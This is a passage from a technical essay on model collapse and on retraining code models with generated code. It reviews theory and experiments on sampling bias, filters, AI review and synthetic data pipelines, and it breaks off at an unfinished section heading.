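The risk of losing a pattern by chance in this way depends on how many independent uses it has in similar code. Among a billion functions, a pattern with a frequency of one in 10,000 occurs about 100,000 times. If those uses are independent, random sampling changes the count by roughly 300 from one round to the next, so the pattern has practically no chance of disappearing. But the number of independent uses can be much smaller than the size of the corpus suggests. A pattern specific to Pharo can appear only in Pharo code, and one programmer's choice copied into a thousand forks of a project is still a single independent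 use.

Sampling noise also affects common traits, because an error in one round becomes part of the next round's data. If each round adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the total error settles at 1/(1 − λ²) times the variance from a single round, which is 1.2 times at λ = 0.4 and 5.3 times at λ = 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version for repeated retraining and finds that ordinary confidence regions, which count only the latest round's noise, can miss the stable model much more often than their stated error rate. Anyone who estimates feedback from successive models, as Hardt proposes, would have to widen the margin of error to include noise from earlier rounds.

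Sampling settings can remove rare patterns from a generated corpus of any size. Top-p sampling ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps just enough of the top ones to reach a total of p, and discards the rest. Suppose there are three ways to write a line, which people choose 90%, 7% and 3% of the time, and each begins with a different token. With p = 0.95, the program keeps the first two and never writes the third, so all examples of the third must come from people. Its share of the training set falls from 3% to 1.8% at λ = 0.4, or to 0.3% at λ = 0.9, and stays there. Models trained on the mixture still learn the pattern but never generate it.

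Lowering the temperature has a related effect. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and at 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is amplification in the sense above, because the most probable option gains at every round. Suppose people choose style A over style B 60% of the time, and every model fits its training data perfectly. At λ = 0.9, style A's share of the training set rises from 60% to 68%, 80%, 91% and 95% in successive rounds, and settles at about 96%. At λ = 0.4 it settles at about 70%. The fresh code keeps style A from reaching 100%, but at λ = 0.9 a mild human preference still grows until almost all the code is in one style, even though people's preferences never change.

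### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse usually means the loss of quality and rare patterns when successive models train on model output. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, but imperfect training and models too limited to represent the data can add further error.

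Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues assume in their theory that each model learns only from its immediate predecessor's output. (Their *Author Correction* (2025) fixes an error in the symbols that state this assumption.) When they repeatedly refit a normal distribution to its own samples, its variance goes to zero while its mean wanders arbitrarily far from its original value.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the entire training set, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. The later models predicted the original articles less well and sometimes produced text that the first model would never have written. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly.

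The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples, because the models generated their text with beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it suppresses rare ones by itself and may have caused some of the narrowing.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of sampling bias on image generators. (MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) Without sampling bias, the quality and variety of the images fell over successive generations of models. When the researchers sampled closer to the most typical images, quality held up but variety fell even faster. If the same holds for code, a collapsing model might keep writing programs that look fine individually even as their variety shrinks.

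Alemohammad and colleagues also compared three sources of training data. Training on generated images alone caused the fastest decline, and adding the same fixed set of real images in every round only delayed it. Adding enough fresh real images in each round stopped the decline. In one simulation with a normal distribution, where each round had 100 fresh and 900 generated samples, the error settled at a level that didn't depend on the first model. This agrees with Hardt's result that the starting point's influence fades when training on a mixture. A modest amount of generated data helped because it carried information from real samples in earlier rounds, but the helpful amount was smaller when the sampling was biased.

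Both papers circulated as preprints in 2023, and replies about retained real data soon followed. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that retraining is stable near a good model if the first model is close enough to the data and each round includes enough of the original data. Write s for the number of generated samples per real sample. Their condition is

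s·(1 + L·e/γ) < 1/2,

where e is the distance between the data and the best model of the chosen type, L limits how quickly the curvature of the loss varies with the data, and γ is the curvature at the best model. Even if the best model is perfect, so that e is zero, the proof allows only one generated sample for every two real ones, which is a generated share of a third. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their own experiment with pictures of faces, a half-and-half mixture gave about the same quality as real data alone.

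The proof also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's weights and that training changes them only slightly. Developers usually train each new large language model from scratch, which doesn't meet that assumption.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose each round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger training sets don't explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement sets grew just as fast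 but contained only generated stories.

They also proved that replacing data and accumulating it have different effects in linear regression. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds as much error as the first, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the i-th round adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total stays below about 1.65 times the error from the first round.

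Accumulation was less effective for images. In an experiment with a simple face generator, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories used in the text experiment. A source that the loop couldn't alter stabilized these models, and it didn't have to be written by humans.

In public repositories, generated code partly replaces human code and partly accumulates alongside it. Repositories stay online for years, but crawlers don't collect their commit history, so when an agent rewrites an old module, the human version drops out of the next crawl. A model developer who keeps earlier crawls still has that version.

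Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that much of the disagreement about model collapse came from differing definitions. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in loss, a rise without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one of the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which is a stable loop with an offset in the terms used above. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the images had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as avoiding collapse because the distance had stopped growing.

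Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how long collapse would take. In the chain where models only copy finite samples, the expected number of rounds until a single pattern is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. They conclude that, with the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This rules out rapid total collapse only when patterns disappear by chance. The chain doesn't include truncated sampling or systematic shift, either of which can change a corpus within a few rounds. They forecast that loss won't rise catastrophically but that models will lose some rare data, though nobody knows how much.

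Averaging over many chains can also hide a collapse. In the 5,000-function example, the pattern disappears in 61% of chains and becomes more common in the others, so its average frequency doesn't change. A developer runs only one chain and never sees the average, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up far from the truth.

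By 2026 the main question was what happens when nobody can tell human data from generated data. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), existing proofs of convergence relied on a growing set of original real data and on parametric models, which are fully described by a fixed number of parameters. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) did without labels separating real from generated data but kept a parametric model, the normal distribution. In each round they drew a batch partly from the true distribution and partly from the current model, added it to the pool, and refit the mean and covariance to the whole pool.

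They find that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the fresh shares of the pool add up to infinity. Hardt derived the same condition for unlimited data, so finite samples affect how fast the loop converges, but not whether it does. When λ is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with only human data. When λ is above one half, it falls as N^(−2(1−λ)). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data at λ = 0.9 and about 10^15 times as much at λ = 0.99.

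The threshold at one half makes sense in light of Hardt's accumulating pool. An early error fades as t^(−r/(r+g)), and squaring this gives the rate that Turgeman and Tirer found. Sampling noise falls as one over the square root of the sample size. When more than half of the new data are generated, early errors fade more slowly than the noise and come to make up most of the total error. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, this made the error at λ = 0.9 rise by 25% before falling.

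It also affects how much a perfect detector of generated data would help. When λ is below one half, discarding the generated samples improves the estimate by a limited factor. When λ is above one half, the benefit keeps growing with the size of the pool. With a million samples and λ between 0.9 and 0.95, the human samples alone were equivalent to about a thousand times as many independent samples as the mixed pool.

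However, a mean and a covariance capture little about rare patterns. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on unlabelled mixtures. It improved on the first model at every generated share below 1, but at high shares the improvement eventually stopped. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might fix this plateau. The plateau could equally be an offset caused by systematic error, which the refitted normal distribution doesn't have.

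Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found that counting the items in a rare category can hide the loss of its typical members. They retrained image generators on small pools of fresh and generated pictures of clothing, and added random noise to the generated pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the category and scattered the real bags away from its centre. In a corpus of code, the number of files that import an unusual library might similarly hold steady while the uses that made the library worth having disappear. The pools had only 128 examples and the noise was deliberate, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to code.

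None of these experiments used code. A compiler or a test can reject a bad code sample but not a bad story or picture, so code models need their own experiments.

### When people imitate the models

All the reassuring results rely on a source of data that the models don't influence. In Hardt's mixture it is P\*, and in the work of Turgeman and Tirer it is the true distribution from which the fresh samples come. For public code, that source is the people who write without a model, but models still influence them indirectly, because they copy examples from repositories that models helped to write and learn habits from colleagues who use the tools.

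A further extension of the mixture shows how much this matters. Suppose that people who write without a model follow the model's habits for a fraction i of their choices and their own habits for the rest. The part of the training set that still pulls towards P\* is then (1 − λ)(1 − i), and the loop behaves as if the generated share were

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − i).

| Generated share λ | Imitation i | Effective generated share | Gap left after five rounds | Stable offset |
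|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.67c |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 2.3c |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 9c |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 19c |

If imitation is complete, nothing reverses models' changes to the code. Models that copied the code exactly would leave it unchanged, but if each model shifted it by c, the shifts would add up without limit, even if people typed most of the code themselves.

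*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model collapses if it receives information, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of its own. A model that trains only on generated data can avoid collapse if the model that generated the data learned from stable sources. Programmers who learned everything from models would count as another unstable source in such a network, even if their code were labeled human-written.

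Programmers are unlikely to imitate generated code completely, because bug reports, new processors and changes to libraries also affect what they write. These pressures act mostly on what code does. They have much less effect on style, such as names, comments and layout, so imitation could go furthest there.

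## Experiments that retrain code models on their own output

A model retrained on its own output might keep its abilities, or even improve, if compilers, tests and reviewers filter enough bad code out of the next training set. Researchers have tried this several times, with results ranging from an almost total loss of ability to a clear gain.

### Review as a filter

Let p(c | x) be the probability that the current model writes program c for task x. Song and colleagues describe any kind of review by a function r(x, c), the probability that the review accepts the program. The accepted programs then have the distribution

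q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for that task that the review accepts. The next model trains on q instead of p, so a filter changes training only by giving some programs more weight and others less.

Suppose 20% of the duration parsers a model writes handle "1.5h" correctly and the other 80% don't. They all compile, so a compile filter leaves the share of correct parsers at 20%. A test that includes "1.5h" accepts only the correct ones. A hurried reviewer might approve 90% of the correct parsers and 45% of the flawed ones. Correct parsers would then make up 0.18/(0.18 + 0.36), or a third, of the accepted code.

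If every model copies its training data exactly and the reviewer's habits don't change, each round doubles the odds of a correct parser, because 0.90/0.45 = 2. The odds go from 1:4 to 8:1 in five rounds, so the share of correct parsers rises from 20% to 89%. But a small bias in the wrong direction also compounds. A reviewer who approves 60% of the flawed parsers, perhaps because they're shorter, and 50% of the correct ones would reduce the correct share from 20% to 9% in five rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses such biased filters in linear regression and finds that the benefit depends on the filter's bias, its selectivity and the number of generated samples.

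### When a model approves its own work

The reviewer in this example stays the same while the model changes. With a self-filter, the model that wrote the code also supplies r, so the standard can change from round to round. Song and colleagues prove that in one case such a filter has no effect.

Assume that for a given task, the model approves every program it might write with the same probability κ. The share it accepts is then

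Z = sum of p(c | x) · κ over all programs = κ,

because the probabilities p add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula gives q = p·κ/κ = p. The accepted programs have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones, so the next model learns the same thing. This is true whether κ is 1 or 0.25. At 0.25, the developer merely has to generate four times as many programs to fill the training set.

The main question is whether self-filters end up in this state. Song and colleagues expect them to, because other research has found that language models score their own output too favourably. They argue that as a model's style narrows, so does the range of code it rates highly, and it approves worse code with more confidence.

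Some models, however, can detect many of the vulnerabilities in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models each reviewed vulnerable programs they had written, and together they flagged 70 of 89. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. Yet telling models to write secure code reduced vulnerabilities by only about four percentage points on average. Models can evidently recognize flaws that they still write, and a self-filter can use that ability to remove flawed code. How well the filter works also depends on how much sound code it rejects, since a model that flagged every program would catch every flaw.

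A self-filter can also do harm by selecting the wrong programs. For example, keeping the code that is most predictable to the model has much the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. It favours code that is already common, whether or not that code works.

### AI review in place of human review

On GitHub, the reviewer is often a different model from the writer, or the same model with different instructions. Song and colleagues cite a GitHub post reporting 60 million code reviews by Copilot. They also prove a lemma about how far such reviews can move the training data from what human reviewers would have accepted.

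Let ε be the largest difference, over all programs, between the AI reviewer's probability of acceptance and the human reviewer's. Let z₀ be the smallest share of the model's output that the human would accept for any task. If you add up the absolute differences between the two accepted distributions, the total is at most

2ε/z₀.

The total can never exceed 2, which would mean that the two reviewers accept entirely different programs.

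The bound has two equal parts. The AI reviewer weights each program differently by at most ε, and dividing by the human's acceptance share turns this into at most ε/z₀. The overall acceptance shares also differ by at most ε, so rescaling them to add up to 1 contributes at most another ε/z₀. (The paper's appendix groups the terms differently and proves only the looser bound 2ε/(z₀ − ε), but the tighter one is correct.)

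With ε = 0.05 and z₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.2, a tenth of the maximum. If humans would accept only 10% of the generated code, the same ε allows a difference of 1.0, so agreement between the reviewers matters more as the code gets worse.

As stated, the lemma is too strict to have much practical use. A single program that humans always reject and the AI always accepts makes ε equal to 1, even if no model ever writes it. But the same proof works if ε is the average disagreement over the programs the model writes, which researchers could measure.

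The closest available evidence is *SWE-PRBench*, in which Kumar (2026) gave eight models 350 pull requests that human engineers had already reviewed. With only the changed lines and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the problems the humans had raised. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. This suggests that models and human reviewers disagree substantially, but it doesn't give a value for ε, because collaborators eventually merged all 350 pull requests and Kumar compared comments rather than decisions. Human reviewers also miss problems, and some of the models' other comments may have been correct.

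A second AI reviewer is not fully independent of the first model, even if another company built it, because both probably learned from the same public code. If most duration parsers in that code misread "1.5h", the reviewer is likely to accept the same bug when the first model repeats it, and its approval adds another copy to the code that the next reviewer learns from.

### Five rounds with four models

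Song and colleagues compared filters by repeatedly retraining four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote Python programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. The main runs included no fresh human code, although natural-language text about code made up 20–30% of the training data for two of the models.

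They compared five filters, including none at all:

- The compile filter accepted any program that Python could compile.
- The quality filter accepted programs of at least 50 tokens without too much repetition.
- The perplexity self-filter kept the quarter of the programs that the model found most predictable.
- The binary self-filter scored each program by how much more likely the model was to call it "good" than "bad", and kept the top quarter.

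The table shows the share of problems solved after five rounds on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ first and MBPP+ second.

| Model | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 0.171 / 0.294 | 0.073 / 0.019 | 0.079 / 0.034 | 0.061 / 0.069 | 0.061 / 0.032 | 0.104 / 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 / 0.582 | 0.043 / 0.082 | 0.098 / 0.127 | 0.085 / 0.098 | 0.085 / 0.101 | 0.122 / 0.071 |
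| StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 / 0.492 | 0.104 / 0.172 | 0.085 / 0.074 | 0.092 / 0.098 | 0.085 / 0.114 | 0.122 / 0.066 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.287 / 0.388 | 0.134 / 0.214 | 0.171 / 0.090 | 0.110 / 0.132 | 0.134 / 0.175 | 0.159 / 0.148 |

Every combination ended far below its starting point. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.238 to 0.008 or lower with every filter.

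Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs external checks. Their scores don't fit this conclusion well, because the binary self-filter finished highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, the unfiltered versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama beat all of their filtered versions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that no filter was consistently best, so their recommendation depends more on the theorem and on how much of the accepted code was valid than on the benchmark scores.

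For Qwen2.5-Coder in round five, the compile filter raised the valid share of accepted code from 33.4% to 89.8%, while the self-filter left it at 32.0%. But "valid" includes programs that stopped because a library was missing. In a similar analysis of 500 programs, only 11–12% of the compile-filtered code ran without an error, and 76–78% failed at an import. Imports usually come at the top of a file, so Python had probably run very little of those programs. By round five, the compile filter was also rejecting only one program in ten, so it could change at most a tenth of the training distribution.

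### How far to trust the ranking

The differences between filters are also small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder's final scores of 0.043, 0.098 and 0.122 correspond to 7, 16 and 20 solved problems. Song and colleagues describe drawing 200 attempts at each problem, which should give much finer scores, but every HumanEval+ score they report corresponds to a whole number of problems. The compile filter and the self-filter differ by only four problems, and each result comes from a single training run.

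The ranking also changes from round to round. In round four, the unfiltered Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.128 and the version with the binary self-filter scored 0.085. In round five, the unfiltered model fell to 0.043 and the self-filtered one rose to 0.122. After round one, the unfiltered model had scored 0.262 and the compile-filtered one only 0.122. On a summary measure that counts all the rounds, training without a filter came out best for both models that Song and colleagues examined this way.

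Another of their tests also points to random variation. They reversed some of an external filter's decisions and measured how much of the model's original HumanEval score remained after five rounds. The model kept 23% with the accurate filter, 4% when they reversed 5% of the decisions, 18% at 10%, and 26% at 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to the filter's calibration. But it's hard to see why a filter that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong would beat an accurate one, and differences between training runs are a simpler explanation.

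The evidence that self-filters come to approve programs regardless of quality is similarly weak. Song and colleagues report that the binary filter's approval scores rose while correctness fell. But that filter always keeps the top quarter of programs, so higher scores can't make it accept more, and it can only fail by ranking programs badly. The perplexity filter's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 24% for SantaCoder, but for StarCoder2 it was 24% in both the first and last rounds.

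Adding a little fresh code didn't help either. When verified outside code made up about 5% of each training set, the model kept 18% of its initial score, compared with 25% without it. According to the mixture formulas in the previous section, a 5% share would close a gap only slowly, so this test is weak evidence about whether fresh code protects a model.

The decline is much clearer than the ranking, but repeated retraining may not have caused most of it. Without a filter, SantaCoder went from 28 solved problems to 15 in the first round and to 12 by the fifth. Across the four models, the first round accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the total loss on HumanEval+. Fine-tuning on any 5,000 programs might do some of this damage, and a control model fine-tuned on human code would show how much.

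### Ten rounds and a different measure

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran a longer experiment with a smaller model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples, had it write a new data set of the same size, and trained the next model on that data set. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new model only on the previous model's unfiltered output.

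Evertz and colleagues measured the perplexity of the generated code, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss and is higher for less predictable text. They always computed it with the first model, the one fine-tuned on the original data. Both the average perplexity and its spread grew over the generations, so the first model predicted later models' code less well on average. They interpret this as degradation, though they don't report whether the programs worked. Perplexity doesn't show this, because unusual code can be correct and a common bug can have low perplexity.

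The original samples weren't a purely human baseline, as another code model, StarCoder2, had written them and an execution check had filtered them.

In the unfiltered runs of Song and colleagues, by contrast, the training loss mostly fell, going from 0.109 in the first round to 0.040 in the fifth for Qwen2.5-Coder. The two findings are compatible, because a model's code can become more predictable to the model itself while moving away from what an earlier model would have written. Song and colleagues explain this narrowing with a derivation based on a linear approximation, not with measurements of the trained models. In the approximation, each round stretches some directions of variation in the code more than others. If each round scales the strongest direction by 1 and the next strongest by 0.8, the ratio of their variances grows about ninefold in five rounds.

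### Why some self-training works

Retraining on generated code can also improve a model, at least for one round. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 contest problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of LiveCodeBench problems to 55.3%. On hard problems, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so it hadn't improved by losing variety. All six models in the study improved.

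Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how they sampled the training data. At some points in a program, such as after `if n ==`, only one continuation is right, but the model still gives some probability to many wrong ones. At others, such as the first line of a function, several approaches are equally good. Their sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens and then, in the best configuration of one search, used a temperature of 2.0 to make the remaining probabilities more even. By their account, fine-tuning on this output taught the model to avoid the wrong tokens while keeping several approaches likely where more than one would work.

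Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got the opposite result from unfiltered code. Qwen3-4B became worse at LiveCodeBench after training on its own raw solutions, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. It improved when it trained only on solutions that passed its own checks. The model checked each solution in three ways, several times each, and accepted it only if every verdict was favourable. The best version gained 8.3 percentage points on the coding tests, and the method didn't require running any code. The two studies may disagree about raw output because they used different sampling settings, but their models and training procedures also differed.

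Both studies stopped after one round, so neither shows whether the gains would last. Cutting off unlikely tokens might remove errors in the first round but rare, correct techniques in later ones. Both studies do show that a self-filter can be useful and that training a model on its own code doesn't always cause losses as large as those in the first round of the five-round experiment.

Improvement can continue for more than one round with a very strict external filter, such as a machine-checked proof of correctness, which few programs on GitHub have. *Formal Disco* (2026) started with programs by Claude and then repeatedly fine-tuned a Qwen model to write programs with such proofs. The model succeeded more often over time, and its programs became more varied in the four features that the researchers tracked. The researchers had selected the training data to maximize variety in those features,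 so the result suggests that a developer can counter the narrowing through data selection, but it is not evidence that variety increases by itself.

Security flaws can accumulate even without retraining. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had models rewrite the same programs repeatedly and found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. When asked to improve security, the models often fixed the obvious problems but added new ones. Coding agents edit existing repositories in a similar way, so a program might go through many such rewrites between two crawls. None of these studies tracked vulnerabilities across generations of retrained models.

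### From these experiments to GitHub

The five-round and ten-round experiments resemble the worst case for public code, in which models write everything and nobody fixes it. The models were also small by 2026 standards. A larger model writes fewer broken programs, but its remaining errors might not fade with retraining.

The training also differs. Developers usually train a new model from scratch on trillions of tokens that mix generated code with older human code and ordinary text. These experiments instead fine-tuned an existing model on a few thousand or tens of thousands of samples. Such concentrated training can quickly overwrite abilities that the samples don't exercise.

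Compilation is a poor substitute for human review because it detects syntax errors but doesn't show whether a duration parser returns the right number. Human reviewers judge that, and they can also ask for changes. The formula for r treats review as a choice between accepting and rejecting, but on GitHub a reviewer who notices the "1.5h" problem can have the author fix it. The corrected parser then enters the corpus even if the model had almost no chance of writing it. Reweighting can't introduce new programs this way, because a program with zero probability before the filter still has zero probability after it.

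### Designing a more realistic test

A better experiment would vary the generated share of the training data, for example from 10% to 90%, and fill the rest with new human code from each period. It would compare unreviewed generated code with code checked by compilation, tests, AI review or real human review, including the revisions that reviewers request. Control models would train on the same amounts of code, all written by humans, to separate the effect of retraining on generated code from that of the training procedure.

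These experiments quickly become expensive. Testing three shares of generated code under four kinds of review, with three repetitions and five rounds for each combination, takes 180 training runs before any controls. The tests would also have to be larger, because distinguishing a success rate of 10% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,800 independent attempts per model, and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems.

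Experiments should have several models contribute to the shared corpus, as they do on GitHub. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained small text models on one another's output for up to 20 rounds. The number of different models that gave the best performance kept increasing after the tenth round, so an experiment that uses only one model or stops early could miss the benefit of variety.

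The software that draws the samples can also cause a collapse by itself, so it needs checking. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained text models using vLLM, a popular program for running language models. When they set one random seed for a whole batch, every request received the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeated those draws in every generation. After three generations, the share of four-word sequences in one model's output that were distinct had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15. It was still 0.95 with a new seed for each generation, and stayed above 0.99 with a separate seed for each request.

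Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models tested became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. For code, researchers would therefore have to measure variety and correctness together, along with security flaws and whether rare but useful techniques survive.

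## How model builders use generated code on purpose

The code models in Song and colleagues' five-round experiment got much worse after training on their own programs. Developers of current models also train on generated code, in far larger amounts, and their models keep improving. The difference is that they usually have a stronger model write the code, choose what it writes, and mix the result with files from repositories. The code portion of the 10.6-trillion-token corpus in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical example, combines permissively licensed public files with generated rewrites, code reviews, tests, explanations and translations between programming languages.

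### Rewriting public files

A developer can have a model improve a file from a public repository before using it as training data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) describes SwallowCode, a 16.1-billion-token Python collection built this way, and reports the measured effect of each step.

They started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2. They first dropped the 9.7% that Python couldn't compile, then another third that scored low on pylint, a program that checks code for style violations and common mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the remaining files twice. The first pass applied Google's Python style guide, adding descriptive names, type annotations and short explanations. The second made each file self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into more instructive ones.

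Fujii and colleagues compared the stages by training Llama-3.1-8B on a further 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changing only the code between runs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests.

| Code in the training mixture | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Python from The Stack v2 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
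| Only files that compile | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| Only files that also pass pylint | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After the style rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After the second rewrite | 54.0 | 48.1 |

The two filters together added less than three points on HumanEval, and the two rewrites added more than fourteen. Fujii and colleagues also tried using Llama as a filter, keeping only files that it rated at least 6 out of 10. The model trained on those files scored 39.5, no better than with pylint alone, although rating the files took almost as much computation as rewriting them.

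None of the four stages runs the code, so a rewrite of `parse_duration` might have better names and still turn "1.5h" into five hours. The new information comes mainly from the rewriter, a model with 70 billion parameters whose output trains one with 8 billion. Researchers call this distillation. Some of what the rewriter passes on may be familiarity with the HumanEval benchmark, which dates from 2021, since the rewriter's training data run to December 2023. Fujii and colleagues found no close copies of HumanEval prompts in SwallowCode, but they checked for subtler leakage only with a mathematics benchmark, which doesn't rule it out for code.

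### One rewriter's habits

In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) rewrote code in 15 languages as part of a collection of more than 500 billion generated tokens. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of original code, rewritten code, or an equal mix of the two, and tested it on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

| Training code | HumanEval | MBPP |
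|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| Rewritten | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Half and half | 30.5 | 60.3 |

The sharp drop in MBPP scores comes largely from function names. Some MBPP problems require names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, which break Python's naming conventions. The rewriter, gpt-oss-20b, had changed such names to lower case throughout the training data. The model trained on this data did the same in its answers, so the tests called functions that didn't exist. Fujii and colleagues saw a drop of about ten points for the same reason and stopped using MBPP.

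Both groups argue that the model can still solve the problems. That's probably right for Python, but the result is a warning about the corpus, because one rewriter's preference removed a naming habit so thoroughly that the next model often failed to use such a name when the task required it. Naming is a less obvious explanation for Java, where the score fell from 20.7 to 3.7 with rewritten code and was only 3.8 with the half-and-half mixture.

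Gupta and colleagues repeated the Python rewriting with smaller models. After 10 billion tokens of training, the MBPP score was 5.6 with code rewritten by gpt-oss-20b, 63.0 with code from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and 57.7 with code from the 1-billion version. The HumanEval scores were 34.1, 38.4 and 32.9, respectively. The smaller models followed the style guide less consistently, which preserved some of the original variety. AI judges also compared samples with those in a rival data set, and gpt-oss-20b's rewrites won far more often than the 4-billion version's. Choosing between these two rewriters by the judges' ratings would therefore have meant picking the one that led to lower scores on both benchmarks.

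The results for the smallest rewriter also suggest that rewriting does more than transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. This rewriter had a third as many parameters as the model it helped to train, yet that model scored 32.9 on HumanEval, higher than the 26.2 and 29.9 that Gupta and colleagues got from two sets of original Python files. Tidier code may be easier to learn from, or closer to what HumanEval tests.

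Including some original code helps keep the training mixture varied. When Gupta and colleagues raised the share of original code from zero to 20% in a mixture of several kinds of generated data, the MBPP score rose from 38.6 to 52.9, while the HumanEval score stayed at about 40.

### Exercises with answers

Model builders can also turn a repository file into a new programming exercise. In *UltraData-Code*, DeepSeek-v4-flash reads a file that implements an algorithm and writes a task, an analysis, a solution and tests in a single call. The resulting collection has about 150 billion tokens.

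The researchers trained a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each mixture, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences in score. With broadly filtered repository code, the model averaged 27.0 on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions. With files selected for algorithmic content, it averaged 47.0, and replacing half of those files with exercises raised this to 57.1. On problems in other programming languages, the three scores were 18.2, 27.2 and 39.5.

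Choosing files by subject mattered much more than choosing them by apparent quality. In a smaller Python comparison, a model scored 37.1 when trained on files selected only for algorithmic content, 24.0 on files selected only by a quality score, and 25.2 with neither selection. About 92% of the Python files had passed the quality threshold, so that filter removed few of them.

These benchmarks consist mostly of short, self-contained problems, which favours training data of the same kind. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes data matched even more closely to a benchmark. Its developers extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval and combined them to generate about 14 million problems. GPT-OSS-120B wrote five solutions to each, and 15 million problem-solution pairs remained after cleaning. A higher HumanEval score after such training is weak evidence that the model has improved at other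 programming work, such as maintaining a job scheduler.

Model builders can remove many bad examples by running the generated code. Gupta and colleagues generated exercises from five templates, executed each one and discarded about 28%, which left 22 million exercises, or 13 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of these exercises scored 42.7 on HumanEval, compared with 41.5 for one trained on 125 billion tokens of rewritten files, though the templates imitated common benchmarks.

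### Who writes the tests

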